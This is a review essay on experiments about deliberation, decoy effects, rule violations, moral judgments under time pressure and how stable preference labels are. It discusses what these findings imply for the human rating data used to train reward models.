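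Critics pointed out that the participants who deliberated had to keep thinking for the full four minutes, even if they had finished sooner. John Payne and colleagues (2008) let people stop when they liked, and they did at least as well as the distracted participants. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier studies and traced the reported advantages to small samples. So there is no good reason to give raters a puzzle to solve between reading two answers and judging them.

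The jellybean result concerns how consistent a rating is, not whether people find the best option, so the failed replication doesn't refute it. The failed replication does weaken the theory behind the result, because Nordgren and Dijksterhuis rely on the same view that conscious thought is narrow and misses most of a complex object.

### A decoy that loses its pull

A shopper can buy two litres of petrol for €3.00 (offer A) or three litres for €4.20 (offer B). B is cheaper per litre, but working that out takes some arithmetic. The station then adds a third offer of two litres for €3.40. Nobody should want it, since A is the same amount for less money, but it makes A look like a bargain, and more people choose A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the third offer a decoy.

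In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) observed the effect appear and then disappear within a single choice. Participants saw sets of petrol offers like these for 20 seconds each and could change their selection at any time. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random and paid them according to the offer they had selected at that moment. If they had not yet selected one, it used a random offer. Participants could therefore expect to earn more by selecting a sensible offer early and correcting it later. They made their first click after about five seconds and their second about four seconds later.

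In the first experiment, with 111 people, the offer that the decoy made look better was at one point 25 percentage points more popular than its rival, but the gap was close to zero by the end of the 20 seconds. In the second, with 198 people and almost no students, the gap fell to about a third of its peak. Most of the decline came from people revising their choices. Part of it came from a change in who had answered, because people who were slow to make their first click were less prone to the effect to begin with.

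The one exception was that the decoy kept influencing choices to the end when the two main offers cost the same per litre. Neither choice was a mistake, so there was nothing for further arithmetic to correct. Joe is in the same position in the cafeteria, where he picks the prominent dish because nothing else separates the two.

Earlier studies that Gaudeul and Crosetto review complicate any simple rule about speed. People show less of the attraction effect with a second or two to decide than with five, presumably because they haven't noticed that the decoy is a worse version of another option. One study also found that the effect grows when people have to justify their choice, since "It is the same as that one, only cheaper" is an easy reason to give. Extra time for arithmetic weakened the decoy's effect, while having to give reasons strengthened it, so a developer who added both to a rating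 task could not tell which had changed the labels. Raters who rank several answers together are most exposed to the effect, because a clumsy near-copy of one answer can serve as its decoy.

### Catching people breaking their own rules

An outsider can identify mistakes in buying petrol by comparing prices per litre. Most choices have no such standard, so some economists have let people supply their own. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mainly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They then gave the participants gambles on which people often break those rules, and finally showed them where they had done so.

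The rules came from the standard theory of rational choice. To give the first stage real consequences, the researchers set it up so that if a participant adopted a rule, the computer might apply it to new gambles at the end and pay the participant based on the result. Participants who declined the rule would make that choice themselves. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A", to check whether people would accept whatever rule they were offered.

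Suppose a student adopts the rule about irrelevant alternatives, under which a person who picks one gamble from three should still pick it when one of the others disappears. Later the student meets these three gambles:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10, otherwise nothing
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6, otherwise nothing
- White: a 20% chance of $7, otherwise nothing

A student picks black on a screen offering black, grey and white, but picks grey on another screen offering only black and grey. White is a worse version of black, so it may have worked as a decoy.

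In the last stage, the student sees both choices beside the rule, with a neutral note that the rule implies black on the second screen. The student can satisfy the rule by switching the second choice to black or the first to grey, drop the rule and keep both choices, or leave everything as it is. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original gamble as a mistake if the student changes it to fit the rule, and count adopting the rule as the mistake if the student drops it. Their method doesn't measure which gamble is better, so a student can become consistent by switching from grey, which pays $2.40 on average, to black, which pays $2.00.

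About 85% of participants adopted any given rule, and about 10% adopted its opposite. Adopting a rule did not help people keep it. People broke rules they had adopted 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw their violations, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the opposite rules, they changed their gambles in only 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. The 20% figure suggests how often people will defer to a rule on a screen even when the rule makes no sense.

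The totals don't show the large differences between rules. The table gives the share of violations that participants repaired by changing their gambles, first for each rule and then for its opposite.

| Rule | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Changed gambles to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing a third option does not change the pick | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Consistency: the same pair gets the same pick every time | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
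| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence: swapping an outcome that both gambles share changes nothing | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

For dominance, the rule that most participants had wanted to follow, participants were, if anything, more willing to change their gambles to fit the opposite rule, although 16 cases are too few to be reliable. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data. The original analysis had treated every violation as a separate piece of evidence, so a participant who broke many rules counted many times. After Bayle and colleagues corrected for this, participants reliably favoured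 the sensible rule over its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. This matters for later research because 55 of the 86 later papers they reviewed had cited the experiment as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people willingly revise them.

The researchers then reran the irrelevant-alternatives part online with 451 people, the group most like paid online raters. The pattern held but was much weaker. Participants who broke the rule after adopting it repaired 21% of their violations on average by changing a gamble to fit it, against 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the comparable figures were 71% and 17%. Half of the online participants had also adopted the opposite rule at the start, so many of them probably didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

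Participants in the laboratory left 37% of contradictions unresolved, which is hard to interpret. A person may have thought about the rule and rejected it, or may not see how their choices break it. Bayle and colleagues favour complexity as an explanation, and three of the four rules that failed the reanalysis involve mixtures of gambles, which are hard to picture. Tiredness also plays some part. In a version where participants paid a dollar to decline a rule, and so had more conflicts to consider, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

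Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a 500-person online study of the independence rule that recorded response times and included puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. People who scored below average on the puzzles were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who dropped the rule also took longer to make their first click, 41 seconds compared with 28. The more reflective participants may have been more willing to conclude that the rule was wrong for them, but slow clicks can equally come from confusion.

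### Two views of the same investment

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement. The students saw the same investment in several forms, such as a tree with two stages of chance or a version with the final probabilities already worked out. The researchers then showed pairs of answers on one screen and, without stating any rules, asked whether the two situations were different enough to deserve different choices. Students who said yes could keep both answers.

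Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the outset to 8.4% by the end. Circular preferences, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. When asked to reconsider pairs that already matched, students changed 1.9% of them, compared with 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted, so they weren't simply changing answers because they were asked to.

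That check does not address another concern, which is that students who see that two of their answers conflict may guess that the researchers want them to match, a hint they don't get when the answers already match. Benjamin and colleagues concede that their wording added to this hint. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers now recommend "and" instead.

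The second session provides better evidence because students chose again after a delay. Their final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their first choices. Students who revised their answers only to please the researchers might have revised them in a different direction each time, so reconsidering seems to have brought students a little closer to lasting preferences. The gain in agreement is small compared with the large drop in inconsistencies, though most of the students faced different sums of money the second time and so had some reason to choose differently.

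When asked why they had revised an answer, students said 46% of the time that the first choice was a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both replies as endorsing the change, but the second fits at least as well with the idea that people construct preferences while answering.

One kind of inconsistency persisted through all the rounds. Some students made a different later investment when it was part of a plan that began with turning down a safe return, although in theory the option they had given up should not matter by then. The rate of these inconsistencies was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, which suggests that some people care about what they passed up and still care after thinking about it.

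The study also used a statistical model to separate a student's attitude to risk from random error. After the revisions, the error variance was about 70% lower, while the average attitude to risk showed no clear change. If preference labels behaved the same way, a reward model trained on reconsidered labels would rank answers much as one trained on quick labels does, but with wider gaps between their scores. The developer would mainly gain precision, which collecting more quick labels can also provide.

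### People who keep their violations

When Savage found that his choices between gambles contradicted his own theory, he changed one of them and felt he had corrected an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that other people kept their answers when they considered the same kind of problem, in a study with 29 participants and imaginary money. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that Humphrey and Kruse found the same result in newer experiments with real payments.

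Humphrey and Kruse had participants choose between gambles and then read an argument against their choice. Those who had broken Savage's principle read his argument that an outcome two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Those who had kept the principle read the economist Maurice Allais's case for breaking it. Then everyone chose again. In their 2024 experiment, 60 of 147 people broke the principle at first, and 28 of these broke it again after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had kept it, 31 switched to the pattern that Allais defended. The total number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61.

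Reading a single argument moved many people toward the choice it supported, which makes it hard to call their second choice the considered one. A researcher who had shown everyone only Savage's argument would have reported that reflection makes people rational. The choice of argument partly determines the result, and the same would apply to the guidance a developer writes for raters to read before they reconsider a label.

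Benjamin and colleagues had raised a related objection to Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They argued that a rule looks attractive when people see it alone, in simple form, with no reminder of why they might want to break it. They added that the opposite rules didn't help, because they were too absurd to make anyone doubt the sensible ones. In response, Herweg and colleagues dropped the absurd rules, showed participants all their choices under a rule together, and let everyone revise, including people who had never adopted the rule.

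They also chose gambles that give people a motive for breaking the rules. In one pair, both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first offers better odds. However, the same random number determines both payouts, and on a fifth of the numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate that outcome might knowingly choose the second.

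Far fewer participants now wanted the rules, with adoption ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. In the main sample of 237 people, a quarter of the cases were violations that the researchers could clearly classify as intentional or mistaken. They judged about 70% of these intentional, because the participant ended up not wanting the rule and still broke it. They judged about 30% mistakes, because the participant ended up wanting the rule and had changed the choice to follow it.

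The 70% is probably too high. It counts as intentional violators participants who declined a rule at the outset, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything. Some of them will have thought it over, but others will have been tired or confused, and revising a choice took an extra click that keeping it did not. The regret explanation is also less secure than it seems. Half of the participants saw the gambles in a format that earlier studies had found to make such regrets much less noticeable, and they behaved much like the rest. The experiment does establish that the earlier result depended heavily on its setting, since people given different rules and gambles no longer looked like followers of the standard theory who occasionally make mistakes.

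### Which choices improve with thought

People generally assume that deliberation is the better way to decide. Wim De Neys and Matthieu Raoelison reported in 2025 that people rate someone who reasons deliberately above someone who relies on intuition. This is evidence about deliberation's reputation, and a person can admire careful thinking because it signals effort, or because teachers praised it, without comparing the results of careful and quick decisions. If raters share this admiration, they may also favour a chat answer that displays a lot of reasoning over an equally correct short one.

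In a medical trial, Emily Rubin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to an intuitive or a deliberative approach to decisions about life support. Encouraging deliberation neither changed people's specific choices nor improved them. The stakes were as high as any in this literature, so high stakes alone do not make deliberation useful.

The question in the petrol study had a correct answer, which anyone could find in 20 seconds by working out the price per litre. Many rating tasks also have parts with a correct answer, such as checking whether a response kept to the word limit, whether its sums add up or whether it contradicts the document it summarizes. Raters who take longer should make fewer errors on these parts, and a model trained on their labels should learn to get these things right more often.

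Where no outside standard exists, the next best check is to show people conflicts among their own choices. Students who saw that their preferences were circular resolved the conflict 73% of the time. Laboratory participants readily repaired violations of the simpler rules, but much less often those of rules on mixtures of gambles. A developer could show raters a circle in their own labels, or a pair of answers for which they picked a different winner when the order was reversed. The experiments suggest that the developer should also mix in pairs that don't conflict, let raters keep both labels without penalty, and ask again some weeks later to check whether the repair has lasted. The gains may be modest, since participants in the online replication changed their gambles to repair only about a fifth of their violations.

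Deliberation works worst for qualities that people can sense but not easily describe, such as the look of an ideogram or the taste of a jellybean. The humour and warmth of a chat answer may well be such qualities, although nobody in these experiments rated chat answers. For these qualities, collecting several first impressions seems safer than collecting one laboured explanation. If a developer needs an explanation for other purposes, the rater can give it after the label is final, so that it can't change the choice.

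## Experiments on moral judgments made under time pressure

Raters judge whether an answer is harmful, unfair or inappropriate as well as whether it is useful. Psychologists have studied how extra time changes moral judgments, mostly to test Joshua Greene's theory that quick and slow moral thinking favour different answers. Their experiments give a rough idea of how many judgments change when people get more time, but the results conflict on the direction of the change.

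### Greene's theory

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. You are on a bridge over the track beside a very large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger into the trolley's path, which will kill him. In the switch dilemma, you can send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. The numbers are the same, but people accept diverting the trolley far more often than pushing the stranger.

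Greene explains the difference with two processes. The thought of pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional reaction against it, while comparing five deaths with one takes effortful reasoning. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice the utilitarian answer, because it saves the most lives, and refusing it the deontological answer, because it respects a duty not to harm. If Greene is right, people should refuse the sacrifice more often when they have to answer quickly or while distracted than when they have time to think.

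In a 2014 article in the journal *Ethics*, Greene also recommends conscious reasoning for unfamiliar moral problems. He argues that the emotional reaction responds to details that seem morally irrelevant, such as whether the killer uses their hands or a switch. Evolution, culture and personal experience shaped such reactions, he adds, so nobody should expect them to work well on problems that none of the three has involved. A developer who agreed would want slow judgments on questions such as whether a chatbot may imitate a user's dead mother.

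De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against arguing that utilitarian judgments are correct because they come from deliberate thinking and deliberate thinking is correct. He rejects both premises. Against the premise that deliberate thinking is correct, he cites an experiment in which people judged whether problems such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. All the numbers here are even, so a quick guess is that there is no remainder. On problems where this shortcut worked, people with less working memory did better, because those with more calculated step by step and sometimes made mistakes.

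Greene gives specific reasons to distrust a specific reaction, so his argument doesn't need the first premise. It still needs some link between refusing to cause the harm and thinking automatically, and most of the experiments test that link.

### Deadlines and distractions

Greene and colleagues (2008) had 82 people judge moral dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for fives. The distraction slowed decisions to accept the harm by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow refusals, as the theory predicts, but it did not change how often people accepted the harm. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found more refusals among people who answered quickly in dilemmas like the footbridge case, though their two experiments had only 67 and 80 participants.

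*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test. In it, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States answered four dilemmas, either within 35 seconds or only after 35 seconds had passed. Averaged over the dilemmas, people accepted the harm 48.6% of the time under pressure and 45.3% after the delay, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 311 Swedish students, some had to do a tiring attention task and, in some sessions, also remember seven-digit numbers. These students accepted the harm 46.0% of the time, against 50.7% for the rest, which could also be due to chance. Neither treatment clearly changed how often people gave money to charity instead of keeping it.

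The effect of the delay varied between dilemmas, which the averages don't show. In the footbridge case, 25% accepted the push under time pressure and 15% after the delay, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Acceptance of the switch also fell with the delay, from 66% to 59%. But acceptance of throwing a dying passenger off an overloaded lifeboat rose from 46% to 51%.

The time limits make this a weak test of long reflection. The English text of the footbridge dilemma has 121 words, which take about 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, the average Brysbaert found for adults. That left an average reader under time pressure about five seconds to decide, and one in the delay group had to wait only about five seconds after finishing. The researchers checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive, but they used a short puzzle about jellybeans with limits of 7 and 20 seconds.

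Other experiments have had mixed results. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) studied 119 Japanese women at university, who accepted the sacrifice 52.9% of the time when they judged intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* describe two studies by Vega and colleagues (2021) in which faster answers were associated with refusing the harm in one and accepting it in the other, although the second was partly meant to replicate the first.

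Refusals to cause harm are hard to interpret partly because refusing usually means doing nothing. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated reluctance to act from concern for consequences, and found that distraction increased only that reluctance. This would explain why some earlier experiments found more refusals under cognitive load. However, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reports that people under heavy load accepted the harm more often when doing so required action, which a general reluctance to act cannot explain.

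Response time is also a poor indicator of which kind of answer people are giving. Greene's first study found that people were especially slow to approve of harms like the push. McGuire and colleagues (2009) traced this pattern to a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved, and it disappeared when they excluded those dilemmas. Baron and Gürçay (2017) pooled 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict either answer. A likely reason is that people take longer to give answers that go against what most people feel. In a brain-imaging study, Kahane (2012) compared dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive with dilemmas in which it is intuitive. Counterintuitive answers were harder whether or not they were utilitarian.

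The best behavioural evidence for Greene's view compares people rather than experimental conditions. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) linked reasoning ability and a reflective style to utilitarian answers in eight studies. This is compatible with the null results on time, because people who habitually compare outcomes may do so within seconds, while making other people wait may not prompt them to start.

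### A first answer and a second one

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one shows only the net change. If ten people switch from refusing to accepting and ten switch the other way, the totals stay the same. In a two-response design, each person answers the same dilemma twice, first against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots and then without either constraint, so researchers can count the changes in each direction. Bago and De Neys used this design in their bat-and-ball studies.

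Bago and De Neys (2018) used this design on moral dilemmas in *The intuitive greater good*. People accepted the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and refused both times in 10%. They changed their answer in the remaining 16% or so, moving from refusing to accepting in 11% of cases and from accepting to refusing in about 5%.

Bago and De Neys emphasise that 87.5% of the final acceptances had been acceptances from the start, so people rarely needed deliberation to reach that answer. First refusals were much less stable: about half became acceptances (11 of 21), while only about 5 of 79 first acceptances became refusals. This seems to give Greene some support, but careless slips could produce much of the difference. If 85 people in 100 would accept given a free choice, and the deadline makes 13% of both groups give the answer they didn't intend, about 11 would refuse by mistake at first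 and only 2 would accept by mistake. Their second answers would then correct the slips without any deeper reflection.

The design may also understate how much people would change their minds, because someone who has just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Most participants accepted the sacrifice in these dilemmas, so the rates may not apply to harms that most people reject, such as pushing someone off the footbridge.

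People who don't change their answer may still notice the case against it. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) reports three experiments in which people who refused to cause harm also sensed the case for causing it, even while doing a demanding memory task. Many people who refuse quickly are therefore aware of the lives at stake.

### Fairness, repugnance and punishment

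Trolley dilemmas are unlike most questions that raters face. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) reports a preregistered online experiment, with 1,501 participants, on choices closer to ordinary fairness. Participants chose six times between an equal split of money (10 units each) and an unequal one, knowing that the researchers would pay out one of the choices. Half had to choose within seven seconds and took 3.9 seconds on average. The others had to wait seven seconds before choosing and took 10.4 seconds on average.

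| Alternative to 10 each (self, other) | Chose the equal split under pressure | Chose the equal split after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 18 | 64% | 56% |
| 11, 19 | 62% | 52% |
| 8, 16 | 92% | 86% |
| 12, 4 | 70% | 77% |
| 16, 4 | 64% | 65% |
| 10, 6 | 88% | 89% |

Under time pressure, people more often turned down a split that left the other person ahead, even when that split would also have paid them more. Persson and Tinghög conclude that hurried people care more about equality. But when the alternative was 12 for themselves and 4 for the other person, hurried people chose the equal split less often. A weaker concern for the total sum explains both results. It also fits the results of two methods for classifying participants by their overall pattern of choices. Under both methods, the share of people who favoured the largest total was lower in the hurried group, by 8 and 12 percentage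 points. Only one method showed clearly more egalitarians in that group, while the other showed more people who seemed to want the other person to get less.

The same participants judged transactions that many people find repugnant, such as a legal market in kidneys. Under time pressure, 32% would have allowed the kidney market, compared with 29% after a delay. The average over four such scenarios differed by only two percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers had expected hurried people to object more, because disgust comes quickly. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to rating whether an answer is appropriate.

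*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using a 20-round game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other's cooperation. Afterwards, participants could pay a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner, who was a computer program. In the first experiment, with 206 people, those with a five-second limit were less likely to punish a partner who had exploited them and more likely to punish indiscriminately. In the second, with 508 people, a 30-second pause for thought made people more likely to punish exploiters. It also made people who had themselves refused to cooperate more likely to punish a partner who had done the same, so the pause did not simply make people fairer.

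In the third experiment, all 527 participants had the 30-second pause. Those told to consider whether punishment was profitable punished exploiters less than those told to consider whether the partner had been unfair. The effects in all three experiments were small, and the researchers had not preregistered them. Still, the third experiment shows that an instruction to "think carefully" is incomplete if it doesn't say what to think about. The developer's guidelines will often determine what a rater thinks about during the extra time, much as the choice of argument determined which way people moved in Humphrey and Kruse's gambling experiment.

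### The 2025 critique

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that most of this research cannot test Greene's theory because researchers infer the type of thinking from the answer. To treat every acceptance of a sacrifice as utilitarian reasoning, researchers have to assume that people use only two kinds of moral reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes a mistake in applying it. If half of a group accepts the sacrifice, that half may have counted lives while the other half followed a rule against killing, but everyone could equally have guessed. Preference labels also don't show what kind of thinking produced them.

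Quinlan and Cohen also question the materials. When other researchers showed a widely used set of dilemmas to five philosophers, fewer than half turned out to involve a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. Quinlan and Cohen also object to inferring emotion or reasoning from brain scans, because the brain regions involved have several functions.

Cohen and his colleagues have developed a single-process alternative to Greene's theory. In their model, people compare how much they value each option, and they decide more slowly and less consistently when the values are close. The model explains reluctance to push the stranger as a bias towards inaction, which reflects how bad it would be to kill someone by mistake. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for more than 90% of the variation in choices and response times, although its own developers did the fitting. Because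 it predicts exact response times, it is easier to refute than Greene's verbal theory.

Their point about inferring reasoning from answers seems right, but their claim that nothing could refute the theory goes too far, because the theory's prediction about speed was clear enough to be proved wrong. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, had already reviewed the evidence and found no good reason to think that either answer requires deliberation. Greene accepted in reply that neither answer is reliably faster. He still defends two processes, one more emotional than the other, and relies mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. People with damage to a region behind the forehead that helps produce emotional responses accept the sacrifice far more often than others. Quinlan and Cohen consider this evidence ambiguous, because Greene explained some of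 it by changing which regions he thought did the reasoning. Whoever is right about the brain, a developer can't use speed to tell the two kinds of moral judgment apart.

### Whether slower moral labels would be better ones

If the two-response figures carried over to moral labels, people given more time would change about one label in six, though nobody in these experiments rated AI answers. The net effect on training would usually be smaller, because some changes cancel out, but it can matter when opinion is closely divided. When people chose between 10 each and 11 for themselves with 19 for the other person, 62% chose the equal split under time pressure and 52% did after a delay. In the Bradley-Terry model, that reduces the reward gap from 0.49 to 0.08. A reward model trained on the hurried choices would score the equal split clearly higher, while one trained on the slower choices would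 score the two options almost equally.

Developers can't correct quick labels by a fixed amount, because the direction in which extra time changes judgments varies too much. With more time, people in these experiments became less willing to push the stranger, more willing to let someone else end up better off than they did, and more willing to punish.

It is harder still to say whether such a change is an improvement. In the footbridge case, people who waited gave more of the refusals that Greene considers unreliable. Anyone who accepts his reasons for distrusting those refusals has to conclude that the delay made judgments worse on average. Some philosophers reject his reasons. Guy Kahane argues in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014) that such refusals respond to a complex range of factors and are nothing like crude gut reactions. He cites an experiment in which a drug that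 dampened bodily arousal made refusals more common.

Changes in moral judgment are easier to defend when they follow from better information. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes trolley experiments in which Petko Kusev and colleagues spelled out the full consequences of each option. People were then more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, and they decided fastest when they had the full information and chose to save the five. Some of the hesitation in ordinary trolley experiments may therefore come from working out what would happen rather than from moral conflict.

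## How stable raters' preference labels are

In the moral experiments, people changed about one in six answers when they judged the same dilemma again with more time. Raters of chat answers may change their labels more often, even with no extra time or information. Some of the difference between a person's quick and slow labels may therefore be variation that would appear whenever the same person labels something twice.

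### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of label stability. Ten people compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68%). When they had first called an answer much better, they favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it only slightly better.

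A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The same rate would also fit raters who have firm views on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Both calculations ignore the "about the same" option, which participants could also choose.

With so few people, the true rate could plausibly lie between the high fifties and the high seventies, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The conditions also favoured stable answers, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. After seeing these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better, so its reported accuracy of 73% doesn't cover closer comparisons.

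Raters can be more consistent when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, and their scores stayed highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. Similarity is closer to a matter of fact than liking is, so carelessness is probably not the only reason preference labels change.

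### From no opinion to a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked almost random. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that preference labels also contain non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels.

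In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100, researchers found 44 cases where the same rater's scores for an identical answer to an identical message differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Why the score changes | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
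| Constructed preference | Different considerations come to mind each time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the matter and is torn | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

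Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question where raters construct their preferences, and fix the task where raters misread it. They would train on genuine preferences, including unsettled ones.

One proposal for interpreting raters' answers is to treat a change over time as a sign of a non-attitude and a change with the question's wording as a sign of a constructed preference. If a rater's choice depends on the order of the answers, that suggests the rater is answering with as little effort as possible. The proposal also includes asking several questions about the same value to check whether the rater's answers fit together. None of these checks catches a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "comforting", because that rater is perfectly consistent. Finding such differences takes interviews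 or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

The categories are useful, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The researchers looked only at scores that had changed, and they classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that content. This definition largely explains why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. PRISM's raters also scored several models' answers to an opening message side by side, so a plain greeting might have scored 10 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a broken one.

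The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical messages (20%), the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because the answers were different.

### Measuring inconsistency without repeats

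The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues' paper uses another dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In it, 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points.

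Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another way to measure inconsistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

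A ratio near 0 means the rater scored everything in the theme about the same, while a ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across prompts in general.

The inconsistency ratio is a poor measure of instability, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm. Another gives 20 to a prompt from someone who wants to know which household objects are risky so they can avoid them, and 90 to a prompt from someone who wants a method. The second rater has read more carefully but gets the higher ratio. The measure could also be why "consistent" raters appear stricter, since a rater who condemns whole topics will have both low variance within a theme and a high average score.

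The two headline numbers also need correcting. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came from the consistent half and 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The total is 28 of 150, which is probably the source of the 18.6%. Keeping only the consistent half would then change 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, in a dataset full of borderline cases. A useful control would be to keep a random half of the raters and count how many verdicts change.

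Ghafouri and colleagues tested stability more directly by comparing raters' scores on three pairs of prompts that differed mainly in wording and that they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score was also lower for the reworded version, at 65 compared with 80, perhaps because it mentioned maximizing power output, which sounds more like engineering. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences that raters noticed, since a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent.

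### Whether filtering removes honest ambivalence

Filtering could easily remove labels that reflect honest ambivalence. A person who sees good reasons for both answers may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, and look just like someone who is guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may discard valid labels, and say that a rater who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference worth learning from. But most of their checks only record that an answer changed, so the researchers must then judge from the content whether the rater had a real view.

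Labels from ambivalent raters belong in the training data. If a torn rater picks A half the time and B half the time, those labels push the reward gap between A and B towards zero, which correctly represents the rater's ambivalence. If the developer removes that rater, only people with firm views remain and the gap widens. Critics of Rawls saw the same loss of information in his decision to discard hesitant judgments.

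Down-weighting inconsistent raters is less drastic than removing them, and an "unsure" button lets raters report doubt directly. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether either filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

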